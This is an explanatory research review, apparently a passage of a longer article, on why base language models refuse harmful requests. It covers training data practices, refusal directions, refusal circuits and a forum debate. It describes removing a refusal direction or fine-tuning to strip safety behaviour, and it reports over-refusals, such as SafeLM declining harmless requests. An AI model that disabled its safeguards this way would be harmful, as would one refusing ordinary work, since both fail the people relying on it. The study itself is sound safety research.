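- CoCoNot, with requests that a model should not simply carry out
- prompts about the model's identity and its creators, which could teach a base model to describe itself as an AI

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports extracting more than 100,000 refusal-type answers from a Tülu 3 mixture of about 939,000 examples, or roughly 11%. If Olmo 3's sample has the same share, its mid-training data contains about 150,000 refusals.

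That figure is an estimate because the Olmo team used an expanded version of the Tülu data, including examples that Tülu 3's developers created and later filtered out. The actual share could be higher or lower. The report's main description of the processing lists this expansion and a change of format, but doesn't mention removing the safety examples.

Even 150,000 refusals would make up only about one in 1,500 mid-training documents. In Kim and Kim's fine-tuning experiments, a base model learned to refuse from 256 refusals, but those made up a fifth of the training examples. The number of refusals alone is therefore not enough to determine how strongly mid-training affects Olmo 3 Base.

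The change of format affects how the base model would use the refusals. The Olmo team first tried keeping the chat template's special markers. The model then produced markers in its answers, which interfered with the automatic scoring, and its score on a grade-school mathematics test fell from 49.43 to 0. With the markers written as ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team removed the template entirely and separated the messages with blank lines. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, a refusal therefore follows a harmful request with no label marking the assistant's turn. A test that uses only the labels "User" and "Assistant" may miss some of what the model learned from these examples.

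*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested released OLMo checkpoints on 60 harmful requests from AdvBench. The base checkpoint rarely refused, while all four later checkpoints refused nearly every request. If the checkpoints are from OLMo 2, this fits with its mid-training having no refusal dataset. If they are from Olmo 3, the result suggests that a small share of refusals in mid-training isn't enough to make a base model refuse under the prompt used in that test.

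### Removing harmful text

According to the Gemma 2 report, Google instead filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", which should make both the pretrained and the fine-tuned models less likely to produce harmful content. For Qwen3, Alibaba labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject, safety and other attributes, then used the labels to filter and combine data. The published description doesn't include how much text the safety label removed.

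Filtering and adding refusals can both make refusals more likely, but in different ways. Suppose the data contains r refusals, c compliant answers and o other continuations after harmful requests. A model that learned these proportions would refuse with probability

R = r / (r + c + o)

With 10 refusals, 60 compliant answers and 30 other continuations, the share of refusals, R, is 10%. If a filter removes 50 of the compliant answers, R rises to 20% with no new refusals. Adding about 12 refusals to the unfiltered data would also raise R to about 20%.

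A real filter may also remove the refusals. A transcript in which a chatbot declines to explain how to build a weapon still contains the request, so a classifier could flag the whole page. If the filter above removed five sixths of both the refusals and the compliant answers, R would fall to 4%. The outcome depends on whether the filter can distinguish a harmful request from a harmful answer, which is unclear from Google's short description.

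Filtering can leave a model with few compliant answers to imitate, but it can't teach the model a chatbot's refusal phrases and moral explanations, which must come from elsewhere in the data. In the 2024 test, Gemma 2 9B often refused in much the same words as its chat version, so filtering alone doesn't fully explain its refusals.

Google used the same filtering techniques for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, which gives another reason for doubt. Qi and colleagues found that the Gemma 1 7B base model's answers to 85.4% of harmful requests received the highest harm grade. Their prompts differed from those in the 2024 test, and the two models differ in more than their data, but a model trained on data filtered this way can evidently still comply with most harmful requests.

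### Refusals written for pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested filtering and refusals in the same experiment. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text, mathematics, code discussions and synthetic textbooks, and changed how they treated harmful pages. Two classifiers scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers kept the higher score. They then created three kinds of text:

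- **Rewritten pages.** For pages with scores from 1 to 3, a Llama chat model rewrote the content in a safer context. It turned a caption for a 1920 postcard of a lynching, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten set has more than 100 billion tokens.
- **Refusal dialogues.** For pages with scores of 4 or 5, a model wrote a conversation in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative.
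- **Moral education.** A Llama model turned these dialogues into articles like those on an educational website.

In the refusal dialogues, the researchers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations such as "student" and "teacher". Because the dialogues show many kinds of people refusing, the refusals of a model trained on them may depend less on a prompt that introduces an AI assistant.

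The researchers also inserted a special tag at 5% of positions in harmful text. During generation, a program can drop the continuations where the model is most likely to produce the tag next.

Maini and colleagues tested the base models before any post-training by turning harmful requests into unfinished texts for the models to complete. The ordinary base model produced harmful completions for 44% of them, and the safety-pretrained one for 11%. These percentages, called attack success rates, don't show how often the models refused, because a model can also avoid a harmful completion by changing the subject or writing a warning about the topic. The ordinary model gave no harmful completion for 56% of the prompts, even without the added data.

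The researchers measured the effect of each ingredient after further training. They gave every model the same kind of post-training, including refusals, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary mathematics problems, which can undo safety training. Then they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
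| All web text, untreated | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| With moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Full method, with harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest pages made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The gap is only five points, and the mathematics fine-tuning adds another source of variation, so this is weak evidence that filtering does harm. It is still some evidence that filtering alone doesn't make a model reliably decline harmful requests.

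Adding refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points, from 33.6% to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it by another 5.1 points. Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, which doesn't match these figures. They added all of each ingredient at once, so the experiment doesn't show how many refusals a base model needs.

The evidence on excessive refusals is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples in which SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, refused ordinary requests. It declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespeare's style and to design an advertisement for diapers. Two examples don't establish a rate, but they resemble the false refusals that Kim and Kim got from base models when the prompt contained refusals.

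*Beyond Safe Data* also tests a successor method, which adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. On Maini and colleagues' completion test, the attack success rate was 9.89% for the ordinary base model, 2.92% for a base model trained with this method, and 1.01% for a second version. Maini and colleagues reported 44% for their own ordinary model, so rates from the two papers aren't comparable, and only the reductions within each paper are informative.

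Two other projects add safety data earlier in training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds it in mid-training, then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples, of which half, all or none are about safety. The version with none tests whether behavior from mid-training survives later training that contains no safety examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserts synthetic text into an existing pretraining mix and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The researchers argue that developers are more likely to adopt a method that needs no new algorithm. That simplicity would also make the method hard for outsiders to notice, because a data table could list the added text only as "synthetic".

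### Llama and Mistral

Singh cites a broad breakdown of Llama 3's training data in which half of the tokens are general knowledge. That category describes the text's subject, not its form, so it could include encyclopedia articles, questions with answers, or both. The math quiz that Llama 3 8B produced from an empty prompt suggests that the training data included exercises, but it is not evidence about refusals. The researcher who ran that test found little public detail on the data for Llama 2 or for Mistral's base model.

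Kim and Kim point out that developers also haven't disclosed the alignment data for the chat versions in their study. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in their test, so Mistral doesn't seem to have made refusals a priority for that model. It would be odd for a developer to add many refusals to pretraining and then release such a compliant chat model. But the chat version of the newer Ministral 3 8B refused 85.5% of harmful requests, so this reasoning may not apply to it.

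### Trinity Large: two base checkpoints from one run

Arcee AI, unlike these developers, lets readers compare two versions of a model from the same training run, Trinity Large Base and TrueBase. The company says that most base models have "some instruction data baked in", but TrueBase doesn't.

| | TrueBase | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Data phases | First only | All three, with more mathematics and code in later phases |
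| Learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) | Not yet lowered | Lowered toward the end |
| Instruction data | None | Unclear |
| Score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| Score on GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 80.4% | 91.4% |

Arcee AI's own documents conflict on whether *Trinity-Large-Base* was trained on instruction data. The model's page lists its instruction data as "None", but also says that the checkpoint includes context extension, a stage that trains the model on longer texts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for that stage, about 117 billion tokens, as including Flan and other instruction-style examples, added to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Yet the model's page also says the model had no tuning for contexts beyond 8,000 tokens. Either the checkpoint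 includes the extension and was trained on instruction data, or the page is wrong to list that stage.

TrueBase's training data also includes model-written text. Sirovatka and colleagues report more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the whole training mix, about 6.5 trillion of them from rewritten web pages, some in question-and-answer form. Every phase draws on the same general mixture, so TrueBase was probably trained on trillions of these tokens. "No instruction data" therefore means that Arcee added no dedicated instruction collection, and the training data can still include questions followed by a language model's answers.

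Rewriting on this scale could also add refusals by accident. At 500 tokens a page, 6.5 trillion tokens is 13 billion pages. If the rewriting model refused to rewrite one page in 100,000 and nobody removed those replies, the data would contain 130,000 refusals, about as many as the estimate for Olmo 3. That rate is hypothetical, and the real one may well be lower because the team started from high-quality pages. Sirovatka and colleagues don't discuss the problem.

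Arcee's published tests of the two checkpoints measure capabilities, not refusals or assistant boilerplate. Arcee's claim on the *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* page that the model has no built-in alignment describes its training, not measured behavior. Anyone with enough computing power could give both checkpoints the same harmful requests and compare their refusal rates. With 200 requests each, a difference of more than about 10 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. A higher refusal rate in Base would still have several possible causes, because the extra tokens, new data mix and lower learning rate were introduced together.

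### What each developer discloses

The table covers instruction data in pretraining and mid-training, safety filtering, and safety examples. A dash means that the statements above leave the question open, not that the developer denies the practice.

| Model family | Instruction data in pretraining | Instruction data in mid-training | Removal of harmful text | Safety examples or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
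| Qwen | Yes, in Qwen2 and apparently earlier | Yes, in Qwen3-Coder-Next | Safety labels used for filtering in Qwen3 | – |
| Gemma 2 | – | – | Yes | – |
| Llama 3 | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 | Yes, three SFT categories | No separate figure; the SFT categories belong to a two-phase mix | – | Moral-scenario questions, but no refusals mentioned |
| OLMo 2 | – | Yes, Flan | – | – |
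| Olmo 3 | – | Yes, Flan and Tülu 3 data | – | Probably, within the Tülu 3 data |
| Trinity Large TrueBase | None | Saved before this stage | – | None |
| Trinity Large Base | None in the first phase | Conflicting statements | – | – |
| SafeLM (research model) | – | – | Rewritten or replaced with refusals | Yes, refusal dialogues and moral education |

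## Do base models and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism?

The evidence suggests that base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism in some model families and by different ones in others. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, refusals nearly disappeared when researchers removed a single pattern from the activations, as they do in chat models. LLaMA 1 7B kept refusing after the same removal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's pattern looks quite different from the chat version's. Comparing outputs alone can't answer the question, because two models can write the same refusal through different internal mechanisms.

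### How researchers find a refusal direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, its state for that token is a list of numbers called an activation (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a pattern that can be more or less present in the activation.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* computes a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The researchers ran a chat model on all of them and recorded the activations at one layer and one token position, just before the model's answer begins. The direction is the average for the harmful instructions minus the average for the harmless ones:

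r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t) − (1/|S|) Σ x(t)

The first sum runs over the set H of harmful instructions and the second over the set S of harmless ones. x(t) is the activation for instruction t at the chosen layer. If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction would be (2, 0). Averaging cancels most of the differences between individual instructions, such as topic or length.

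Each layer and token position gives its own candidate. The researchers tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one that controlled refusals best.

The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones and uses no information about refusals. For a chat model, this is nearly the same as comparing refused requests with answered ones, because the model refuses nearly all harmful requests and almost no harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that the direction could represent something like "harm" or "danger". They call it the refusal direction only because of what it does in two tests.

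### Adding and removing the direction

One test is to add the direction to a model's activations while it answers harmless requests. If refusals appear, the direction is enough to cause them. With the direction added, the chat version of Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

The other test removes the part of the activations along the direction while the model answers harmful requests. If refusals vanish, the model needed that part to refuse. In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, removing it lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 1%. Both tests worked in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

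Removing a direction is a better test of how a model normally refuses than adding one. Adding a direction can push the activations into a state the model would rarely reach on its own, so it shows only that this state can produce a refusal.

### The direction in base models

An appendix to the same paper checks whether the direction exists before post-training. The researchers took the direction from each of four chat models and measured its presence in the matching base model with the cosine similarity

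cos(x, r) = (x · r) / (|x| |r|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Harmful instructions gave high values in the base models and harmless ones gave low values, much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

The appendix states as background that base models do not refuse, and it gives no refusal counts to support this. It shows that base models represent harmful requests along the same direction. It doesn't show that the direction affects their answers, because it includes no experiment that adds or removes the direction in a base model.

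### Adding and removing it in base models

The researchers who compared three base models in 2024 ran the missing tests. Using 32 pairs of instructions, they computed one direction from each base model and one from its chat version, then added each direction to the base model. Either direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, up from an average of 48%, and also made them refuse harmless ones. The wording of the refusals almost always differed slightly between the two directions.

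Removing the refusal representation nearly eliminated refusals in the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The team interprets this to mean that these models already refuse by the same mechanism as their chat versions, and that chat training strengthens it. This is a stronger claim than the one in the appendix, that the base model has the representation but only later learns to use it to refuse.

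LLaMA 1 7B gave different results. Adding a refusal direction still produced refusals, but the base model's own direction often produced incompetent ones. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Vicuna, its chat version, stopped refusing when the chat model's direction was removed, but not when the base model's was. The team took this as a sign that chat training had changed the mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the newer models.

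They suggested that LLaMA 1 might have a separate direction for incompetent refusals, and that finding it would require different instructions. This is plausible because the formula isolates only the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and people say they don't know in response to both.

The cautions about the team's refusal rates (only three models, LLaMA 1's weakness and sensitivity to the prompt) apply to these experiments too.

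### Using a base model's direction in its chat version

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse transfer in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applying base models' refusal directions to chat models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from Meta's chat version and from a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with refusals identified by their opening phrases.

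| Model tested | Harmful requests, unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 21% | 17% | – | 1% | 59% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |
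| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that a base model's refusal direction has little effect in the chat model. They also computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's version of this direction steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own, so the poor transfer for refusal is not a general problem with moving directions between base and chat models.

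In Llama, removing the base model's direction from the base model itself lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, a difference that chance could easily explain with 100 requests. If the direction hardly controls refusals in the model it came from, its failure in the chat model is weak evidence about whether the two share a mechanism. The researchers also prompted the base model with plain speaker labels and the chat model with its template, and they took the two directions from different token positions.

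The Qwen 1.5 0.5B comparison does not have that problem, because the researchers used the same template, layer and token position for both versions. Removing the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction did. This suggests considerable overlap between the two directions, although Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failed transfer, and adding the base direction worked much less well than adding the chat model's own. If a model's refusal signal lies along one direction, removing another direction with cosine similarity c to it leaves a share of 1 − c² of the signal. With c = 0.5, three quarters would remain, and the chat model would probably still refuse often.

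The two studies seem to disagree about Gemma 2 9B. In the 2024 test, removing the chat model's direction stopped the base model's refusals, but in the test by Du and colleagues, the base model's direction had little effect on the chat model. Both results can be right, for example if post-training keeps the base model's mechanism and adds further ways to produce a refusal. The chat model's direction could then still act on the base model, while the base model's direction would not affect the added mechanisms. Du and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, with directions transferring from chat to base but not from base to chat.

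The refusal direction also depends on the post-training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three safety-tuned versions of each of three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. One version learned from example answers, another from examples that also explained the reasoning behind the safety decision, and the third from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. The direction in the reasoning-trained version differed most from the other two.

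The same base model can therefore lead to different refusal directions, depending on how developers train it afterward. Low similarity between the base model and one chat version may reflect that version's training more than the base model.

### Refusal circuits in base models

Directions describe a pattern in the activations but not which parts of the model produce it. Yu, Huang and colleagues (*SafeEvo*, 2026) looked for those parts in the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They searched for a refusal circuit, a small set of units that writes refusals on its own and without which the rest of the model complies. The units belong to each layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's activation separately. In all three models, the search found a circuit with less than 1% of the units.

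The unmodified base models refused 16–48% of the harmful requests that the search hadn't used. The circuits alone refused all of these requests, and the models without their circuits refused none. On another benchmark, removing the circuit raised the share of requests that got harmful answers from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that a base model's refusals depend on particular parts of the model.

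How the circuit decides when to refuse is less clear. The search favored units that reproduce example refusals to harmful requests, so the resulting circuit might refuse harmless requests too. The 100% figure covers only harmful requests, so it can't rule this out.

The circuits also aren't unique. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same checkpoint, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.26, measured as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their units. Random sets this small would share less than 1%, so the searches weren't picking units at random, but a model evidently has several ways to produce a refusal.

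This makes it harder to compare base and chat models. Yu and colleagues followed the circuit in Llama 3 8B through early safety training and found that the overlap between neighboring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. They started each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit, which favors a high overlap. Independent searches would make even an unchanged model look as if its mechanism had changed.

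Other methods look for what post-training adds. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplants groups of weights between matched base and safety-trained models to see which weights are responsible for refusals, and it points to MLP layers and blocks in the middle of the network. Because this method looks for differences between the two models, it can miss a mechanism they share.

A crosscoder learns one set of features for a base model and its chat version, and measures how strongly each feature appears in each model. Researchers can then sort the features into base-only, shared and chat-only. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) finds that errors in the method affect most of the features a standard crosscoder labels chat-only, so some of them may also exist in the base model. Studies that use crosscoders could easily overstate how many features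 chat training creates.

### More than one direction

Later research on chat models suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds sets of up to five independent directions in every model tested, and any combination of them with positive weights also controls refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five dimensions don't fully capture refusals in general contexts, as opposed to refusals that safety training triggers.

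*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically have a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, though some are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would rarely have a similarity above 0.03, so most of these directions are clearly related. Adding each one to a model's activations has much the same effect. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the categories use, with further features that shape the style of the refusal.

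When two directions have a similarity of 0.5, adding one also moves the activations half as far along the other, which may be part of the reason.

A base model and its chat version could therefore share some directions and differ in others. This would fit the mixed results for Gemma 2 9B and might explain why removing one direction failed in LLaMA 1. However, these three papers mainly study chat models, so we can only guess how many directions a base model uses.

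The comparison is also complicated because some refusals are moral and others are incompetent. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that chat models learn to decline for lack of knowledge and for safety from different data and at different training stages, so internal differences between the two kinds may reflect training history. To control for this, the researchers trained both kinds into the same models under one protocol. Nobody has controlled for training history in the comparison of LLaMA 1 and Vicuna, where the base model often pleads ignorance and the chat model gives moral explanations.

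Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied a model that writes out its reasoning before answering and found that its refusals depend on the reasoning text as well as on the activations. This may not be true of other reasoning models, but it suggests that comparisons between a base model and a reasoning model need to take the written reasoning into account.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

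A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent the model's recognition of harm, its tendency to refuse, or a mixture of both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that chat models represent the two separately. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families and finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

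The appendix's result has a simple explanation if base models recognize harm without always refusing. A model trained on web text would learn to tell bomb-making from baking because the two subjects lead to different text, and post-training could then connect that distinction to refusals. The removal test doesn't fully separate harm recognition from refusal either. If a model refuses because it recognizes a request as harmful, removing that recognition would stop the refusals, as would removing the refusal mechanism.

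*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) also provides evidence on when recognition of harmful content develops. It introduces a detector that identifies such content from a model's activations, and tests it on checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The score, F1, combines the share of harmful items the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 100.

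| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| After 1 billion tokens | 50.1 |
| After 17 billion tokens | 66.4 |
| After 42 billion tokens | 72.1 |
| After 839 billion tokens | 78.4 |
| Finished base model, about 5 trillion tokens | 80.0 |
| Chat model | 90.2 |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement during pretraining came in the first 42 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. Post-training added another ten points, so it sharpened an existing distinction between harmful and harmless content.

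### What a shared mechanism doesn't show about its origin

At the rate Šekrst measured in Dolma, 42 billion tokens would contain the phrase "as an AI language model" only about 12 times. The early checkpoints can't have learned to recognize harm from that phrase, and they probably saw very little chatbot text of any kind. But the checkpoint scores measure only recognition, and a model could learn to recognize harm from ordinary text and later learn to refuse from chatbot transcripts.

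The results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B show that these models could refuse before post-training, but not how they learned to. Training on example refusals, on chatbot answers from the web, or on people turning each other down could all produce a direction that passes both tests. A base model might even use the same mechanism as its chat version because both learned from similar instruction data, one during pretraining and the other afterward. This is a real possibility for Qwen 1.5, since Alibaba probably included such data in its pretraining.

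A difference in how base and chat models refuse is also ambiguous evidence. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna may refuse differently because LLaMA 1 was not trained on ChatGPT's output, but fine-tuning Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations could also have replaced a mechanism that LLaMA 1 already had. To find out where a mechanism came from, researchers would need to repeat the adding and removing tests on models that differ only in their pretraining data.

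## Are the refusals caused by added data, by chatbot text on the web, or by ordinary prediction?

Ordinary prediction is probably enough to make a base model refuse some harmful requests, since LLaMA 1 7B and Pythia 12B did so with little or no chatbot text in their training data. It doesn't explain why Qwen3.5-9B refused nearly everything, or why some newer models refuse in a chat model's words. The most likely reason for the Qwen result is data that Alibaba added on purpose, and the chat-style wording must come from chatbot text of some kind. The phrase "As an AI language model" needs a separate explanation, because hardly anyone wrote it before such models existed.

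### What each explanation predicts

Safety filtering and added instruction data are both choices by the developer, but they predict different things, so the table treats them separately.

| Explanation | Models from before ChatGPT | Wording of refusals | Naming the wrong developer | Effect of the prompt | Checkpoints before and after instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or safety data added on purpose | No refusals, unless the developer added such data early | That of whoever wrote the answers, often a chat model | Possible, if another company's chatbot wrote them | Most refusals in the format of the added data | Refusals rise |
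| Safety filtering | Refusals only in filtered models | That of the remaining text, mostly human | No | Small | No change |
| Web contamination | No refusals | ChatGPT's phrases and moral explanations | "Developed by OpenAI" | Most refusals when the prompt looks like a shared chat | Little change |
| Ordinary prediction | Refusals | Short, human, often incompetent | The AI company that people write about most | Large, because it depends on the speaker's role | Little change |

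Several of these causes can act on one model at once. As with stock phrases, the probability of a refusal is a sum over the scenes that the prompt could be introducing:

p(refusal | prompt) = Σ p(scene | prompt) × p(refusal | prompt, scene)

Suppose that, given only speaker labels, a base model continues the text as a chat with an AI assistant 20% of the time, that these assistants refuse 60% of harmful requests, and that nobody refuses in the other continuations. The model then refuses 12% of harmful requests. If adding a description of a polite assistant raises the share of AI chats to 95%, the refusal rate becomes 57%, although the assistants still refuse 60% of harmful requests. Chatbot text in the training data can raise both figures, because it adds examples of AI chats and of refusals within them. A higher refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show which figure rose.

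The older models give a rough baseline. With plain speaker labels, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and LLaMA 1 refused about half. Ordinary prediction could explain a newer model's rate if it falls in that range, although other causes may have contributed. Qwen3.5-9B is the only newer model with a published rate far above that range.

### The debate under *Base LLMs refuse too*

One commenter under *Base LLMs refuse too* suspected that the developers had put the three models through some safety fine-tuning before release, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. When someone reported that Pythia also refused, the commenter replied that this "changes my mind somewhat", but still found it hard to imagine people writing that particular refusal.

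Another participant objected that a model trained on filtered data, or given instruction data late, has still learned to predict text from the internet. Someone replied that nobody disputed that the model learns to predict text, only that all of the text comes from the internet, since synthetic text and private instruction data don't.

The longest comment attributed the refusals to the developers' data choices. The commenter noted that Alibaba had included instruction data in Qwen2's pretraining data and that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data. They guessed that the filtering explained refusals more than ChatGPT's output did, but admitted that LLaMA 1 didn't fit this explanation. They later withdrew the comment, writing that LLaMA 1's refusals strongly suggested an artefact of the training data. The 2024 team credits Lawrence Chan with pointing out the filtering and the synthetic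 data, so the withdrawn comment is very probably his.

He may have withdrawn too much. LLaMA 1 shows that a model can refuse without the data practices he had described, but those practices could still have raised the refusal rate in Gemma 2 or Qwen. He kept the narrower claim that filtered and synthetic data, along with ChatGPT contamination, are a large part of why modern base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently. This claim fits the evidence better than his original one, because newer models differ from older ones more clearly in wording than in refusal rate.

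Arthur Conmy, one of the four people who wrote the post, offered a guess about the refusal rate. After a discussion with Achyuta Rajaram on Twitter, he suggested that "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" is extremely common online. He noted that this fits LLaMA 1's many incompetent refusals. It also fits one of Šekrst's counts. Šekrst found "I don't have access" 72 times per billion tokens in the Pile, a corpus from before ChatGPT.

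A common phrase can't fully explain the refusals, however, because the base models in the 2024 test rarely refused harmless requests. The models must also have learned that some requests are refused more often than others, perhaps from forums where users turn down questions about drugs or hacking.

Two other participants disagreed about whether a refusal is the natural continuation of a harmful instruction. One thought it reasonable to predict that an assistant will refuse. The other, cdt, didn't find that obvious and suggested that explicit refusals may be more common on the internet than in real life.

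### Does the speaker's role change the prediction?

One commenter suggested that if ordinary prediction causes the refusals, a character called a "henchman" should have fewer scruples than one called an "assistant". *Are base models aligned by default?*, a write-up of one person's weekend experiment, comes close to testing this. The experimenter wrote 28 scenarios in which a user makes a questionable request, such as for an email that impersonates a bank and asks for login details. Each prompt ended with "I would choose to", and the experimenter looked at the 20 most probable next tokens in Qwen3 base models of five sizes.

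The score is the probability of refusing verbs like "refuse" and "decline" divided by the combined probability of those verbs and complying verbs such as "help" and "write". The experimenter also ran versions that began "As a moral person" and "As an immoral person".

| Qwen3 base model | Share for refusing verbs, no character given | Difference between the moral and the immoral character |
|---|---|---|
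| 0.6B | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 4B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 14B | 0.76 | 0.81 |

For the fake bank email, the largest model gave refusing verbs a share of 0.93 with the moral character, 0.88 with no character and 0.06 with the immoral one. The same model can predict refusal or compliance for the same request depending on one word about the speaker, which wouldn't happen if it followed a fixed rule against phishing.

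The scores are less decisive than they look. When the prompt gave no character, the 14B model put only 11.5% of its probability on refusing verbs and 3.5% on complying ones. Most of the rest went to punctuation and words like "do". The experimenter's word lists also omitted "comply", the most probable word for the immoral character and the bank email. In a scenario about posing as a licensed physician, refusing verbs stayed below half at every model size when the prompt gave no character.

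If Alibaba trained all five sizes on similar data, the larger models predict more refusals because they learned more from it, so a rise in refusals from older to newer models could partly reflect capability. But Qwen models are a poor choice for isolating ordinary prediction, because Alibaba's data probably contains many exchanges between a user and an AI, and the scenarios all begin with "a user". Running the same test on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, would avoid this problem.

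### Qwen

The case for added data is strongest for Qwen2, because Alibaba has disclosed that it added such data. A commenter under *Base LLMs refuse too* reported that Qwen2 base models reliably follow both the Qwen 1.5 chat template and plain speaker labels, and score about as well on standard benchmarks as the instruction-tuned versions. Models that had learned only from web pages would be unlikely to do either.

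Web contamination can't easily explain the refusal rate. In the test by Peng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate was 68 points higher than that of Ministral 3 8B, a model of about the same size that also came out long after ChatGPT. If both models had learned to refuse from the same public web, their rates should be closer. The gap suggests that the developers trained the models differently, perhaps by adding refusals, filtering more heavily or using more text in chat format. Peng and colleagues suggest filtering or safety-oriented examples as a possible cause, but they didn't test either. If their prompt used the chat templates, part of the gap may exist only because Qwen handles its template better.

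The smallest models may also have learned to refuse mainly in a chat format, as they would from instruction data. Qwen 1.5 0.5B refused harmful requests in its chat template. Qwen3 0.6B, asked in plain prose what it would choose to do, gave 15% of its probability to verbs that meant complying and only 0.2% to verbs that meant refusing. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models come from different generations and most of Qwen3 0.6B's probability went to other words.

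Added data is the best explanation for Qwen's refusal rate, although Alibaba hasn't said that this data contains refusals, and no Qwen base checkpoint from before the instruction data was added is available to compare. Ordinary prediction presumably contributes too, as the effect of the "immoral person" prompt shows.

### Gemma

Filtering, which commenters naturally suspected as the cause of Gemma 2's refusals, doesn't explain their chat-style wording or why Gemma 1 complied so readily after the same kind of filtering.

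Gemma 2 9B had trouble with Google's own template, but the trouble ended after small changes such as calling the answering party "assistant" instead of "model". This is evidence against Google having added many instruction examples in that template, since the base model should then have handled it well. The result fits better with learning from web text, where "assistant" is the common label for a chatbot and few pages contain Google's markers.

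This makes web contamination the most likely source of the wording, but doesn't rule out instruction data added as plain text, as the Olmo team did. One commenter thought that Google hadn't trained Gemma 2 base models on synthetic data from larger models, but gave no source.

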